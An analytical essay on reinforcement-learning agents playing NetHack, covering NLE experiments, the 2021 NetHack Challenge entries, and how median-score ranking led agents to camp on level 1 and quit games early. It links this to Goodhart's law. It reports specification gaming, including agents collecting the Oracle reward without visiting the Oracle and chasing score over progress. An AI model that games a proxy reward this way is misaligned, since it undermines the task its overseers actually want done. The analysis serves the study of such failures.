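This method is awkward to use in NetHack because almost everything in the game is new. An agent can see a new layout simply by starting another game. Küttler and colleagues suspected that bonuses for novelty would not be enough, and in their trials, agents trained on the bonus alone made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when every game used the same dungeon. In the main experiments, they therefore added the bonus, at a tenth of its usual size, to the task's own reward.

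### Results after a billion steps

Küttler and colleagues trained agents for four characters: a human Monk, a dwarvish Valkyrie, an elven Wizard and a human Tourist. They trained each agent for one billion steps and averaged the results over five training runs. They reported that 863,918,816 characters died during the project.

In the staircase task, the baseline reached the stairs in 77% of games with the Monk, 75% with the Valkyrie, 80% with the Wizard and 50% with the Tourist. RND raised the success rate to 91% for the Monk and the Valkyrie, but lowered it to 67% for the Wizard. Agents learned to kick open locked doors, which surprised Küttler and colleagues because a kick that hits a wall hurts the character and can kill it. They also learned to search repeatedly for hidden passages.

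In the eating task, the Monk and the Tourist start with food, and eating all of it at once brings quick reward at the risk of choking to death. The Valkyrie had to learn to hunt, and survived longest, for 1,713 time steps on average. The Oracle task was too hard for every agent. One Valkyrie found the Oracle, apparently by luck, in one game out of thousands. (In later work, agents learned to collect this reward without going to the Oracle at all.)

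In the score task, the baseline averaged 748 points with the Monk, 573 with the Valkyrie, 314 with the Wizard and 11 with the Tourist. The Monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. With RND, the averages rose to 780, 647, 352 and 219. The Monk's and the Wizard's average depths did not change, so their extra points came from something other than descending. Larger networks also scored more, but were no better at finding the stairs.

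Küttler and colleagues single out a Monk that reached dungeon level 11 and experience level 7 with 4,260 points. Their list of the best games includes another Monk that scored slightly more, 4,408 points, but reached only dungeon level 9. The deepest character on the list, a Valkyrie, died on dungeon level 12 with 2,176 points, the lowest score of the three.

The strangest entry is a Tourist trained with RND that scored 1,432 points before a grid bug, one of the weakest monsters in the game, killed it. It had reached dungeon level 7, worth 300 points, but was still at experience level 1. A character reaches experience level 2 at 20 experience points, so its kills must have earned fewer than 80 points. The remaining 1,000-plus points most likely came from gold, although Küttler and colleagues report turning off automatic pickup in this task. The character had more points than most of the Monks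 but was hardly stronger than when it started.

### Rewarding exploration instead of score

The scout task rewards an agent only for uncovering new squares, not for killing anything. Once the agent has seen most of a level, the best place to find more squares is the next level down. Küttler and colleagues also recorded these agents' in-game scores, so they can be compared with agents trained on score, which had the same network and the same amount of training.

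| Character | RND | Score task: mean score | Score task: mean depth | Scout task: mean score | Scout task: mean depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | No | 748 | 5.4 | 372 | 5.3 |
| Valkyrie | No | 573 | 4.8 | 331 | 5.1 |
| Wizard | No | 314 | 3.5 | 222 | 3.8 |
| Tourist | No | 11 | 1.1 | 105 | 2.7 |
| Monk | Yes | 780 | 5.4 | 416 | 5.5 |
| Valkyrie | Yes | 647 | 5.0 | 304 | 4.6 |
| Wizard | Yes | 352 | 3.5 | 231 | 3.8 |
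| Tourist | Yes | 219 | 2.6 | 119 | 2.8 |

The scout agents went deeper in six of the eight comparisons, usually by a small margin, but scored lower in seven. Without RND, the score-trained Monk reached an average depth of 5.4, which is worth $50 \times 4.4 = 220$ points under the score formula. It earned about 528 points in other ways, mostly by killing monsters. The scout Monk got nearly as many points for depth, about 215, but only 157 for everything else, 70% less than the score-trained Monk.

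At this stage of the game, two agents' scores can differ by several hundred points only because one fights more. A researcher who followed the recommended procedure and compared the two Monks by average score would conclude that one was twice as good as the other, and would not learn that both reached the same depth.

The scout agents did not necessarily play better, since their characters were weaker. The scout Monk averaged experience level 2.2, against 3.2 for the Monk trained on score, and the extra fighting might have helped later. Apart from the Tourist without RND, the agents trained on score descended about as far as those rewarded for exploring. Some of the differences in depth are too small to mean much, since they come from only five training runs and the published averages have no margins of error.

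Küttler and colleagues suggest that avoiding fights works because it makes an early death less likely and keeps the character at a low experience level, so the game sends weaker monsters against it. Some human players delay gaining levels for the same reason. If the explanation is right, the scout agents should survive longer than the score-trained ones. With RND, they did for all four characters. Without RND, only the Wizard survived longer, and the other three died sooner. The explanation may be partly right, but these results don't settle it.

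Training on score produced a lower score than training on exploration in only one case, the Tourist without RND (11 points against 105). A Tourist rarely earns points at first, so an agent trained on score gets too little reward to learn even how to score more. The scout task rewards nearly every step into unknown territory. The RND results fit this explanation, since adding a novelty bonus to the score reward raised the Tourist's average from 11 to 219.

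## The 2021 NetHack Challenge: rules, entries and results

Küttler and colleagues had tested only their own agents, each trained for a single character. In June 2021, Facebook AI and several partners opened the problem to everyone with the NetHack Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (Facebook AI, 2021), the organisers asked for agents that could win reliably or, as they thought more likely, score as high as possible. They also wanted a "showdown" between neural agents and symbolic bots, so they invited NetHack's hobbyist bot makers to take part.

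### The rules

Teams could build their agents by any method, on their own computers. To rank the entries, the competition platform AIcrowd ran each agent on a rented machine with four processor cores and one graphics processor. The game and the scorekeeping ran on a separate machine, where the agent couldn't tamper with them.

Hambro and colleagues, who organised the Challenge, wrote a new NLE task for it. The task offered 113 actions, the full keyboard, up from 23 in the 2020 score task, so an agent could now put on armour, cast spells and, in principle, offer the Amulet. Pop-up messages and menus no longer closed by themselves, so the agent had to close them. NLE picked a new role, race, alignment and gender for every game, so teams could not enter an agent that played only Valkyries.

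The organisers ranked agents by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. If nobody won, the median would decide. In a game with strong and weak roles, that is very different from ranking by the mean. Suppose an agent scores 50,000 in every game with the four easy roles and 1,000 in every game with the other nine. If all thirteen roles come up equally often, its mean is

$$\frac{4 \times 50000 + 9 \times 1000}{13} \approx 16077$$

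but its median is 1,000, because it plays most of its games with the other nine roles. Making its Valkyries even better would not help. Its authors would have to work on the roles it plays badly.

From June to October, AIcrowd ran each submission through 512 games within two hours, an average of 14 seconds per game. The top 15 entries in each track advanced to a test phase in the last two weeks of October. Each team could enter three versions of its agent, and each version played 4,096 games over about a day, or 21 seconds per game. Agents that died early had plenty of time, but an agent that played every game to the length of a human win, say 200,000 steps, would have needed to play nearly 9,500 steps a second in the test phase.

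The home page of the NetHack Challenge (2021) listed four tracks, each with $3,000 for the winner and $2,000 for the runner-up. One was for the best agent overall and one for the best agent from an academic or independent team. Of the other two, one was for agents that used no neural network and one for agents that made "substantial use" of one. Under that wording, a mostly hand-written program could enter the neural track if it used a network for an important part of the task.

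### The results

The Challenge drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions in 144 days. Twenty-eight entrants beat the organisers' baseline agent in the first phase, and 17 went on to the test phase, where eight beat the baseline by a third or more. The organisers write in their web report (NetHack Challenge, 2021) that no agent ascended in over half a million evaluation games. An agent that wins one game in 1,400 has about a 95% chance of winning at least once in 4,096 games, so the finalists' true win rates were probably lower than one in 1,400.

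The winner was a symbolic bot called AutoAscend, with a median score of 5,300. It came first in three of the four tracks and could not enter the fourth, the neural track, according to the team's announcement of its code release, *The 1st place (3/4 tracks) solution source code* (michal_sypetkowski, 2022). Symbolic bots also came second and third overall, followed by the top three agents from the neural track. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) lists those three in order as RAPH, KakaoBrain and CDGPT5. CDGPT5 is short for Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, a team name unrelated to OpenAI's later language model GPT-5.

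Hambro and colleagues describe AutoAscend's median score as only just above the beginner threshold of 2,000 points. The average winning game on alt.org scored about 1,300 times as much. The bot does well against ordinary human players, though. In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) compared it with nearly 50,000 people who had played on alt.org between 2009 and 2020. AutoAscend ranked in the top 7% by median score and the top 15% by mean score. Many of those people had tried the game only a few times. Among players who had passed the beginner threshold at least once, AutoAscend ranked in the top 15% by median and the top 33% by mean.

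AutoAscend's typical score could vary almost sixfold depending on the role it drew. *Katakomba* (2023) lists its median scores from a large set of games played after the competition: 11,964 points for a human Barbarian, 11,403 for a human Valkyrie, 3,006 for a Rogue, 2,555 for a Tourist and 2,043 for a Healer.

The best games went much further than the typical one. About one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored over 30,000, and similar shares reached dungeon level 10 or experience level 10, though usually not all in the same game. ToneHack, a NetHack enthusiast quoted in the organisers' web report, was encouraged to see agents descend more than 20 levels and score over 100,000. Even those characters were less than halfway down to the Amulet, and most games ended near the top of the dungeon.

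Hambro and colleagues also report a nearly fivefold gain in the median score of neural agents over the 2020 baseline. They had adapted that baseline to the new task and supplied versions trained for 250 million and 500 million steps. KakaoBrain trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, at least 20 times as many, and RAPH left most decisions to hand-written rules, so better learning algorithms can explain only part of the gain.

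### AutoAscend: hand-written strategies that interrupt each other

AutoAscend has one part that tracks the game state and another that chooses actions. NetHack shows only the current dungeon level, and often hides what lies under an object or inside a bag. The bot therefore keeps its own record of every level it has visited, including stairs, shops, altars, items, the age of corpses and the number of times it has searched each square. When an object covers a square, the bot can use a game command to see the terrain underneath. It also records which monsters are peaceful and what its bags contain.

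The bot decides what to do using what the team calls strategies. According to the notes published with the program, *AutoAscend*, each strategy has a condition for starting and a behaviour to carry out, and the programmer can make a strategy repeat, run until something happens, or be interrupted by another. For example, if a monster appears while the bot is exploring a level, the combat strategy interrupts exploration. If the character then loses too many hit points, emergency healing interrupts combat. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven high-level strategies, which share many smaller routines.

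In a fight, AutoAscend considers 34 actions. It can move, hit, shoot or throw, or zap a wand, each in eight directions. It can also write "Elbereth" or wait:

$$4 \times 8 + 2 = 34$$

A hand-written formula scores each action, and the bot takes the one with the highest score. To keep the number of choices small, the bot always fights with the best weapon it has. It uses NetHack's code and NetHackWiki to estimate damage, doesn't fire when a pet is in the way, and calculates how a wand's ray might bounce off the walls. It also avoids hitting the floating eye, a harmless-looking monster that can paralyse its attacker and that people usually learn not to hit by losing a character.

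The team found that managing food improved results a good deal, especially for roles that fight badly. The bot follows three rules.

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until the character is full.
2. If there are none, eat carried food once the character is hungry.
3. As a last resort, pray when the character is fainting, but never within 500 turns of the previous prayer.

These rules left the character close to starvation for long periods. According to Hambro and colleagues' figures, AutoAscend's character fainted from hunger in 93% of games, and about a third of the games ended while it was unconscious. The third rule may be part of the cause, since it applies only once fainting begins. The bot also ran short of food because it spent so long near the top of the dungeon. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes it as staying on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience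 level 8.

Other routines also cover situations that the programmers already knew about. They solve Sokoban, obtain Excalibur, sacrifice corpses at altars for a chance at a magical weapon, and narrow down what an unknown item might be. If the character falls into a bank vault, the bot drops its gold and follows the guard out.

procedural_only, one of AutoAscend's authors, wrote on Reddit that the team had trained MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict a game and uses its predictions to plan, on a simplified set of actions. This did not raise their score, but they still saw "huge potential" in replacing the hand-written combat formula with a trained network.

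### RAPH: a neural fighter inside a hand-written program

RAPH combines hand-written rules with a network in roughly that way. It has separate skills for tasks such as eating, exploring, managing the inventory and fighting, and uses a trained network only for fighting, which brings in most of the score. The program goes through four steps each turn.

1. If the game is waiting for a reply, for example to a long message, answer it.
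2. Update the map of the dungeon and measure the distance to the nearest monster.
3. If a monster is close enough, let the network choose the action.
4. Otherwise, go down a list of hand-written skills in order of priority and use the first one that applies.

The fighting network chooses among 19 actions: eight directions for moving or hitting, eight for shooting, and three ready-made routines for waiting, praying and writing "Elbereth". The hand-written part gives it a summary of the terrain, the monsters and the character's condition, so it doesn't have to process the whole screen. After training, it moved or hit in 66% of its steps, shot in 21.6% and waited in 11%. It hardly ever prayed or wrote "Elbereth".

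RAPH trained its network only on fights. It extracted the stretches of play with a hostile monster in view and joined them end to end, while hand-written skills played the parts in between. In the network's training, one fight directly followed another, even if the character had spent hundreds of turns exploring between them. As a result, most of the network's rewards came soon after the actions that earned them.

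### KakaoBrain: learning the whole game

KakaoBrain, a company research laboratory, trained networks to make every decision, starting from random play. The team used a version of IMPALA, the training method behind the 2020 baseline, but put a lot of work into the networks' inputs and actions.

The same key in NetHack can do different things at different moments. Pressing "a" is normally the command to use a tool, but in a menu it may select the first item. A network that chooses among raw keys has to learn all these meanings. KakaoBrain's network first chooses a type of action, such as throwing, and then, where needed, a direction, an item to use, an item to pick up or a spell. The program offers only the choices valid at that moment. The network also receives descriptions of the items in the inventory and on the ground, and of up to five spells.

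KakaoBrain used a single network for eight of the roles and trained separate networks for the other five with reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate behaviour to help an agent learn. The Ranger got extra reward for killing monsters by firing missiles, the Rogue and the Tourist for killing them with thrown objects, and the Wizard for killing them with spells. The Healer's reward depended on changes in its hit points, to encourage it to heal itself. If losses counted as well as gains, a Healer would get no net reward for getting hurt and then recovering.

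Each of the six networks trained for 10 billion steps on four machines with 16 graphics processors in total. At the reported speed of 100,000 steps a second, that takes about 28 hours per network, or a week for all six one after another. A smaller team could still take part with one consumer graphics card. The CDGPT5 team released a starting program, *nle sample factory baseline*, which trained on one for two billion steps in 22 hours and reached a median score of about 400 points. It often got stuck in menus during training and did poorly with Tourists, Healers and Wizards.

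The three agents therefore divided the work between programmers and training in different ways:

| Part of the agent | AutoAscend | RAPH | KakaoBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to do next | Hand-written | Hand-written | Learned |
| Fighting | Hand-written | Learned | Learned |
| Exploring, eating and handling items | Hand-written | Hand-written | Learned |
| Preparing the network's view of the game | No network | Hand-written | Hand-written |
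| Set of available actions | Hand-simplified | Hand-simplified | Hand-simplified |

### Three times the neural score, or four?

Published accounts disagree about how far ahead the symbolic bots were. Hambro and colleagues say the best symbolic bot had nearly three times the median score of the best neural agent. Piterbarg and colleagues say symbolic agents beat neural ones "by over four times" in median score.

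AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, so a lead of nearly three times would put the neural median slightly above 1,770, while a lead of over four times would put it below 1,325. AutoAscend's median varies too little between test runs to explain this discrepancy. Piterbarg and colleagues measured it again and got 4,918, and *Dungeons and Data* gives 5,422. Those medians are 2.7 and 3.0 times the score of a neural agent with 1,800 points.

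The two papers must therefore be comparing AutoAscend with different neural agents. Hambro and colleagues use RAPH, the winner of the neural track. Piterbarg and colleagues object to RAPH's hand-written routines, and to KakaoBrain's hand-designed actions and separate training for different roles. They treat CDGPT5, which came third in the track, as the best "fully data-driven" agent. The main text of their paper does not show how they arrived at "over four times", but they most likely compared AutoAscend with CDGPT5's final entry.

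Counting the hybrid RAPH as neural explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Without RAPH, the best neural agent would be KakaoBrain, whose median was between RAPH's and CDGPT5's. The higher figure seems to depend on leaving out KakaoBrain as well.

AutoAscend's lead also grows when very good games count for more. Hambro and colleagues report in *Dungeons and Data* that its mean score was close to five times that of RAPH, the winning neural agent. The Challenge's organisers also found a fivefold lead when they compared the highest-scoring game from each track. AutoAscend's mean in its recorded games was 10,105, almost twice its median, because its strongest characters sometimes scored very highly. RAPH's mean, at about a fifth of that, was probably around 2,000, not far above its median. RAPH had fewer outstanding games, perhaps partly because it quit some games early.

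### Why the symbolic bots scored more

The organisers give four reasons for the gap. One is that a programmer can write a plan such as "find Minetown", and the conditions for using it, directly into a bot, whereas a neural agent has to discover that a long series of keystrokes belongs together and serves a purpose. Learning both the larger plans and the steps within them is known as hierarchical reinforcement learning, and the organisers regard it as an unsolved problem.

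Symbolic bots also have an advantage in memory. AutoAscend can look up where it saw an altar 5,000 turns ago, while a neural network has to learn what to remember, often without any reward for doing so. Symbolic bots can also use what people already know about the game. Their developers copied armour values and monster abilities from NetHackWiki, but there was no established way to give a neural agent the same information.

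The fourth reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Picking up a food ration on turn 500 may save the character from starving on turn 5,000. The score rises only later, when the surviving character kills something, and by then the agent has taken thousands of other actions that might have led to the reward. A programmer building a symbolic bot can simply write a rule to carry food.

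procedural_only adds that people come to NetHack with a lifetime of experience. They know that a thrown object flies in a straight line, that a character has two hands, and that one can drink a potion or dip something in it. A network that starts from random play has to learn all this from characters on a screen.

RAPH offers a partial test of the organisers' reasons. Its team wrote its larger plans by hand, kept the map outside the network, used their own knowledge of such games, and trained the network in a way that brought actions closer to their rewards. RAPH therefore had some of every advantage on the organisers' list, yet AutoAscend scored nearly three times as much. AutoAscend's combat formula may have been better than RAPH's network, or its rules for food and items may have been better than RAPH's. Testing RAPH's network inside AutoAscend would help to separate these explanations.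 The closest existing experiment is the AutoAscend team's trial of MuZero, which failed. It gives little support to the idea that a trained network would have done better, though a single failed attempt isn't conclusive.

### Was the comparison fair to learning methods?

All the agents faced the same game, the same random characters and the same limits on computing power during tests, but they had been prepared very differently. In the Reddit discussion that procedural_only started, moschles argued that a hand-written bot will always beat an agent that learns from scratch, because a person has already done the hard thinking for the bot.

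Another commenter, timthebaker, replied that AlphaZero had learned chess from the rules alone and surpassed programs full of human chess knowledge. That refutes the general claim, but in chess, unlike in NetHack, the player sees the whole board and nothing is random. AlphaZero also relies on trying out moves in a simulation of the game, and Facebook AI pointed out that agents in the Challenge could not reset the game to do this. They also could not rehearse on copies of the game, as SWAGGINZZZ had.

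The commenters also disagreed about whether a laboratory with more resources would have won. AlphaZero had needed a huge amount of training, and moschles thought that a laboratory with comparable resources would have won the Challenge easily. In reply, timthebaker argued that rich laboratories had plenty of reason to enter a competition run by Facebook at a leading conference. KakaoBrain's six networks finished behind three symbolic bots despite training for a total of 60 billion steps, but this result doesn't show what a hundred times more training would have done.

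The neural teams had an easier start in some respects, because they could build on two working baseline programs, and most of them did. The organisers supplied no symbolic baseline, so the symbolic teams wrote everything themselves, often many thousands of lines. The symbolic teams also had experience with machine learning. According to the NetHack Challenge web report, both prize-winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural track, but found that their hand-written methods improved faster as they put in more work.

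The raw keyboard was a handicap for a learning agent, and a later experiment suggests how large such a handicap can be. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5 on NetHack without training it for the game. GPT-5 averaged 233 points and dungeon level 1.5 with basic actions, and 1,279 points and level 5.7 with skills written as code. The score was five and a half times as high with the coded skills, a bigger difference than AutoAscend's lead over RAPH. That ratio may not carry over to the networks of 2021, because GPT-5 already knew a great deal about NetHack and each average comes from only 32 games. RAPH and KakaoBrain had also simplified their actions, which should have removed part of the handicap.

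The Challenge therefore fairly tested what a small team could achieve in under five months using any method. It was a poor test of how well the methods learn, because AutoAscend's developers learned the game themselves and wrote that knowledge into the bot. The short deadline does not fully explain AutoAscend's lead, since in early 2024, more than two years later, *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) still described it as better than every other agent at NetHack.

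## How ranking by score shaped the way agents played

After the Challenge, Hambro and colleagues analysed up to 12,288 recorded games for each of eight finalists, four each from the symbolic and neural tracks. They looked at which dungeon levels the agents visited, how long they survived and how each game ended. Some agents never chose to leave the first level. Others quit while their character was still alive.

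Neither habit brings a character closer to the Amulet, but both can raise a median score.

### What moves a median

The ranking put ascensions first but gave no credit for getting closer to one. A bot that improved from dying on level 5 to dying on level 25 still had zero ascensions. A team that thought its chance of winning was negligible could therefore improve its rank only by raising its median score.

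An agent's median is above 5,000 points if more than half of its games pass 5,000. Suppose that all 13 roles come up equally often, and that an agent passes 5,000 in 80% of its games with four strong roles and in 25% of its games with the other nine. Its overall share is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.80 + 9 \times 0.25}{13} \approx 0.42$$

so its median is below 5,000. The team could try to improve the agent in several ways:

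| Change | Games above 5,000 | Median above 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | No |
| Strong characters that pass 5,000 go on to 100,000 | 42% | No |
| Strong roles pass 5,000 in every game | 48% | No |
| Weak roles pass 5,000 in 40% of games instead of 25% | 52% | Yes |

The result in the second row would be by far the most impressive NetHack play, but it would not raise the median. Even perfect reliability with the strong roles would not raise it enough, while a modest gain with the weak roles would, because they make up nine games in thirteen.

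AutoAscend's best games had equally little effect on its ranking. If every role came up equally often, 4,096 games would include about 315 played as Valkyries, and about one in twenty of those, or 16, would pass 30,000 points. Even if all 16 had scored a million, AutoAscend's median would still have been 5,300.

Hambro and colleagues write that the rules gave teams a strong incentive to work on their below-average characters, and many did. KakaoBrain's role-specific networks covered five of the thirteen roles, or 38% of games if roles are equally frequent. AutoAscend's food rules helped weak fighters most. The organisers had hoped for this kind of work when they made the roles random. The same incentive also encouraged teams to keep weak characters out of danger altogether.

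### Staying on the first level

The organisers write in their web report, NetHack Challenge, that many entrants chose to "camp" near the top of the dungeon and build up a score by killing monsters. New monsters keep arriving on a cleared level, while taking the stairs to level 2 earns 50 points only once. For a Tourist or a Healer, going down also brings more dangerous monsters, which may kill the character before it has scored much.

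Hambro and colleagues single out two finalists, RAPH and CDGPT5, which placed first and third among the neural entries. The levels these agents visited suggest that their teams restricted them to level 1. Their characters still occasionally reached deeper levels, because a character can fall through a hole or teleport by accident.

AutoAscend camped on level 1 too, but only until its character reached experience level 8, which takes 1,280 experience points. Those alone are worth

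$$4 \times 1280 = 5120$$

points of score, close to the bot's median of 5,300. If AutoAscend kept strictly to this rule, then almost any game that ended below 5,120 points ended before the bot was willing to go downstairs, and that would be nearly half of all its games. Its typical Tourist, with 2,555 points, would never have chosen to leave the first level.

Waiting to grow stronger can be reasonable play, as BotHack's pudding farming showed. AutoAscend descended once it was strong enough, and a few of its characters got far into the dungeon. But an agent that never leaves level 1 can use its strength only to kill more monsters there.

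Camping on level 1 doesn't explain the order of the neural finalists. KakaoBrain came second, and Hambro and colleagues do not list it among the entries that stayed on that level. The fourth-placed neural entry evidently left level 1 quite often. Its most common killers were dwarves (10% of games), gnome lords (8%) and gnomes (5%), which live mainly in the Gnomish Mines, below level 1. Killers of the other finalists included jackals, sewer rats and giant bats, which a character can easily meet on level 1.

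It is also unclear how widespread camping was. Hambro and colleagues write in their analysis that they "sometimes" saw it, but in their conclusion that "many teams" pursued score at the expense of progress. They name only two finalists that stayed on the first level, so the claim about "many teams" must be based partly on milder forms of camping or on other entries.

### Quitting while ahead

The most common logged ending for five of the eight finalists was "quit". It accounted for 34% of AutoAscend's games, 44% of the symbolic runner-up's and 16% of the third symbolic bot's. Among neural entries, it accounted for 46% of RAPH's games and 11% of KakaoBrain's. For the other three finalists, quitting was not among the four most common endings, so it accounted for at most about 5% of their games.

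Once an agent's score in a game has passed its median score, playing on doesn't improve its rank unless it ascends. Playing on also uses up the agent's limited time, and quitting avoids the gold penalty for dying.

At least one leading team did this on purpose during the competition. In jon_grantham's forum thread *Are the specs for the machine that the evaluations are run on*, Maciej Sypetkowski, an AutoAscend developer, complained that the time limit forced his team into "hacks to maximize the median score", such as quitting once a game had passed the median. Judging from the leaderboard, he thought a team called Panic was doing the same.

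His complaint was that the limit made it nearly impossible to win. At the server's speed at the time, he calculated, an agent could play at most 28,000 steps per game on average, even if it took no time to choose its actions. AutoAscend was already averaging more than 40,000. He estimated that an ascension would take about 400,000 steps:

$$\frac{28000}{400000} = 0.07$$

A bot would therefore have to abandon at least 93% of its games early to have enough time to win some of the others. On this reading, quitting protected its median score and also saved time for the rare game it might win.

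The organisers kept the limit of 30 minutes per game but had AIcrowd remove a delay in the connection between the agent and the game. They estimated that an agent choosing actions at random could then play about 280,000 steps per game in the first phase. Their formula gives 420,000 for the test phase, just above Sypetkowski's estimate of the steps needed to win. But AutoAscend was much slower than a random agent. On Sypetkowski's machine, the game took only about 15% of the running time, and the bot's calculations, which a faster connection couldn't speed up, presumably took most of the rest.

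If an agent quits every game as soon as its score passes its median, about half of its games will end in a quit. RAPH quit 46% of its games and the symbolic runner-up quit 44%, both close to half. These are the two finalists whose score distributions Hambro and colleagues mark as evidence of early termination. They do not mark AutoAscend's, although it quit a third of its games. AutoAscend's best games scored far above its median, so its final version can't have quit every game at that point. It may have used a higher threshold, or many of its quits may have had another cause.

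According to the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the server also stopped any game after a million steps or 30 minutes, and any game that had not passed 1,000 points after 50,000 steps. The agent kept the points it had earned so far. It is unclear from the rules how these games were logged. If they were logged as quits, the figures would include agents that were too slow or stuck, as well as those that quit on purpose.

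### Running out of food

A character that doesn't explore has trouble finding enough to eat. Unvisited levels have food on the floor, but once the character has eaten what was on level 1, it depends on its own supplies and the corpses of monsters that arrive. A hungry character first becomes weak and then begins to faint, and monsters can attack it freely while it is unconscious.

Hunger was a problem for the top three entries in both tracks:

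| Entry | Quit | Died of starvation | Weak from hunger at some point | Fainted at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | 34% | 5% | 95% | 93% |
| Second symbolic bot | 44% | 5% | 97% | 26% |
| Third symbolic bot | 16% | 7% | 88% | 71% |
| RAPH | 46% | 4% | 94% | 29% |
| KakaoBrain | 11% | 3% | 94% | 34% |
| CDGPT5 | At most 5% | 6% | 87% | 40% |

The starvation column greatly understates how often hunger led to death, because more often a character fainted and a monster killed it before it woke up. The log records these deaths under the monster's name, with a note that the character had fainted from lack of food. That note appears in 32% of AutoAscend's games, 18% of the second symbolic bot's and 29% of the third's. A third of AutoAscend's games ended in a quit, so the 32% is nearly half of the games in which its character died.

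Hambro and colleagues think camping probably contributed to these deaths. That is plausible, but the figures don't show a simple link. RAPH stayed on the first level and fainted in 29% of its games, while KakaoBrain, which Hambro and colleagues don't describe as camping, fainted in 34%. The second symbolic bot became weak from hunger slightly more often than AutoAscend but fainted in far fewer games. AutoAscend's habit of praying late may explain much of that difference. RAPH and the second symbolic bot also quit many games early, which gave their characters less time to go hungry.

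Besides starving, hungry characters can die from eating old corpses, which are poisonous, or from praying too often, which angers their god. CDGPT5 lost 721 games to starvation, 672 to food poisoning and 506 to an angry god. Together these make up about 15% of its games, although some of the prayers may have been for healing. AutoAscend, which tracked the age of corpses, lost only 60 games to food poisoning.

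The fourth-placed neural entry starved to death in only 42 games, though it probably managed its food no better than the others. Dwarves killed many of its characters before they had lived long enough to starve. Starvation was partly a result of camping on the upper levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters for long enough that hunger became the main threat.

### What the organisers concluded

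The NetHack Challenge web report says that score and ascensions are "not always well-aligned" and suggests rethinking the objective for future competitions. It acknowledges that camping helped the weakest roles, but says the strategy "will not lead to winning the game".

The organisers still defended the median. They argued that it encourages teams to build robust, general agents, because a team can't reach a high median with a few lucky games or one strong role. The teams' work on weak roles supports this argument. The organisers thought the in-game score should be reconsidered instead.

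Yet the use of a median also partly explains the way agents played. Quitting early would also improve an agent's ranking under a median of some other quantity. If the organisers had ranked agents by median dungeon level, for example, an agent short of time could have quit as soon as it passed its usual depth. The median also made camping more attractive, because an occasional very successful descent earned no extra credit. Under a mean, a team might have accepted a few more early deaths in return for a few much higher scores.

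In dipam's forum thread *Requesting Feedback and Suggestions*, one entrant reported that the same model's median score varied from 400 to 500 between evaluations, and proposed giving every agent a fixed number of games with each role. In the 13-role example above, chance in the draw of roles accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the share of games that pass 5,000. The rest comes from luck within each role, so fixing the number of games per role would have helped somewhat, but playing more games helps more. The test phase had eight times as many games as the first phase, which should shrink random swings by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, reducing a spread of 100 points to about 35.

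Hambro and colleagues proposed that future competitions count achievements, as the Junethack tournament does with its trophies. An agent would get credit for reaching certain points on the way to ascension. Killing another hundred jackals on level 1 would earn nothing unless it helped the agent reach the next achievement. Weak agents would need to be able to reach some of these achievements. If the first were as hard as completing Sokoban, most of the 2021 entries would probably have tied at zero in nearly every game, and the organisers would have needed another way to rank them.

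## Why the score stops tracking progress once it is optimised

Hambro and colleagues defend ranking agents by score on the grounds that humans who win the game have very high scores. Surviving the whole dungeon earns a player many points.

That evidence shows how likely a winner is to have a high score, but researchers who train agents need to know how likely a high scorer is to win, which can be very different. In the 2021 Challenge, some agents scored over 100,000 points, more than eight times the minimum for a win, yet none won.

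Even if score and winning were correlated in both directions, the correlation would describe existing players, and training changes how an agent plays. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against an imperfect automatic judge, gives an example. Suppose long answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. Selecting answers for length then produces longer answers that are no better. In human NetHack games, skilled play over hundreds of thousands of turns produces both a high score and a win. An agent that finds another source of points can score highly without winning.

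### Goodhart's law in NetHack

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern often breaks down when policymakers start relying on it to steer the economy. Researchers now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to measures of many other kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and NetHack has examples of all four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

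Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus a random error:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

Picking the highest values of $M$ also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If progress and error in NetHack both followed a normal distribution with the same spread, a game that scored 1,000 points above the mean would contain, on average, only 500 points' worth of extra progress. A high score would then overstate the progress made, but a higher score would still mean more progress on average.

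That reassurance depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the highest values of the measure. Human NetHack scores contain enormous errors, such as the nine quintillion points that Berry got from a bug involving gold. Hambro and colleagues found that the agents' scores were often heavy-tailed too, though that doesn't show how much of the tail was error.

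Extremal Goodhart happens when people apply a relationship to conditions very different from the ones in which they observed it. Usually optimisation pushes the measure to unusually high values. In NetHack, researchers instead took a relationship seen among winners with millions of points and applied it to agents that died with a few hundred or a few thousand. The formula also has what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, because the value of a new level jumps below level 20.

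Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on one of its causes, and the action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. In the crudest case, a teacher alters the grades and nobody learns more. The player who pasted commands until the score overflowed did much the same.

Killing weak monsters both raises the score and strengthens the character. Reaching experience level 2 takes 20 experience points, and the requirement doubles at each level, reaching 1,280 for level 8. Each experience point from a kill adds four points to the score, however strong the character is. The first 1,280 experience points add 5,120 to the score and seven experience levels to the character, while the next 1,280 add another 5,120 to the score but only one level. An agent that keeps killing jackals on dungeon level 1 therefore gets stronger more and more slowly while its score rises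 at the same rate. This makes the score look like a better guide to progress early in the game than it later proves to be.

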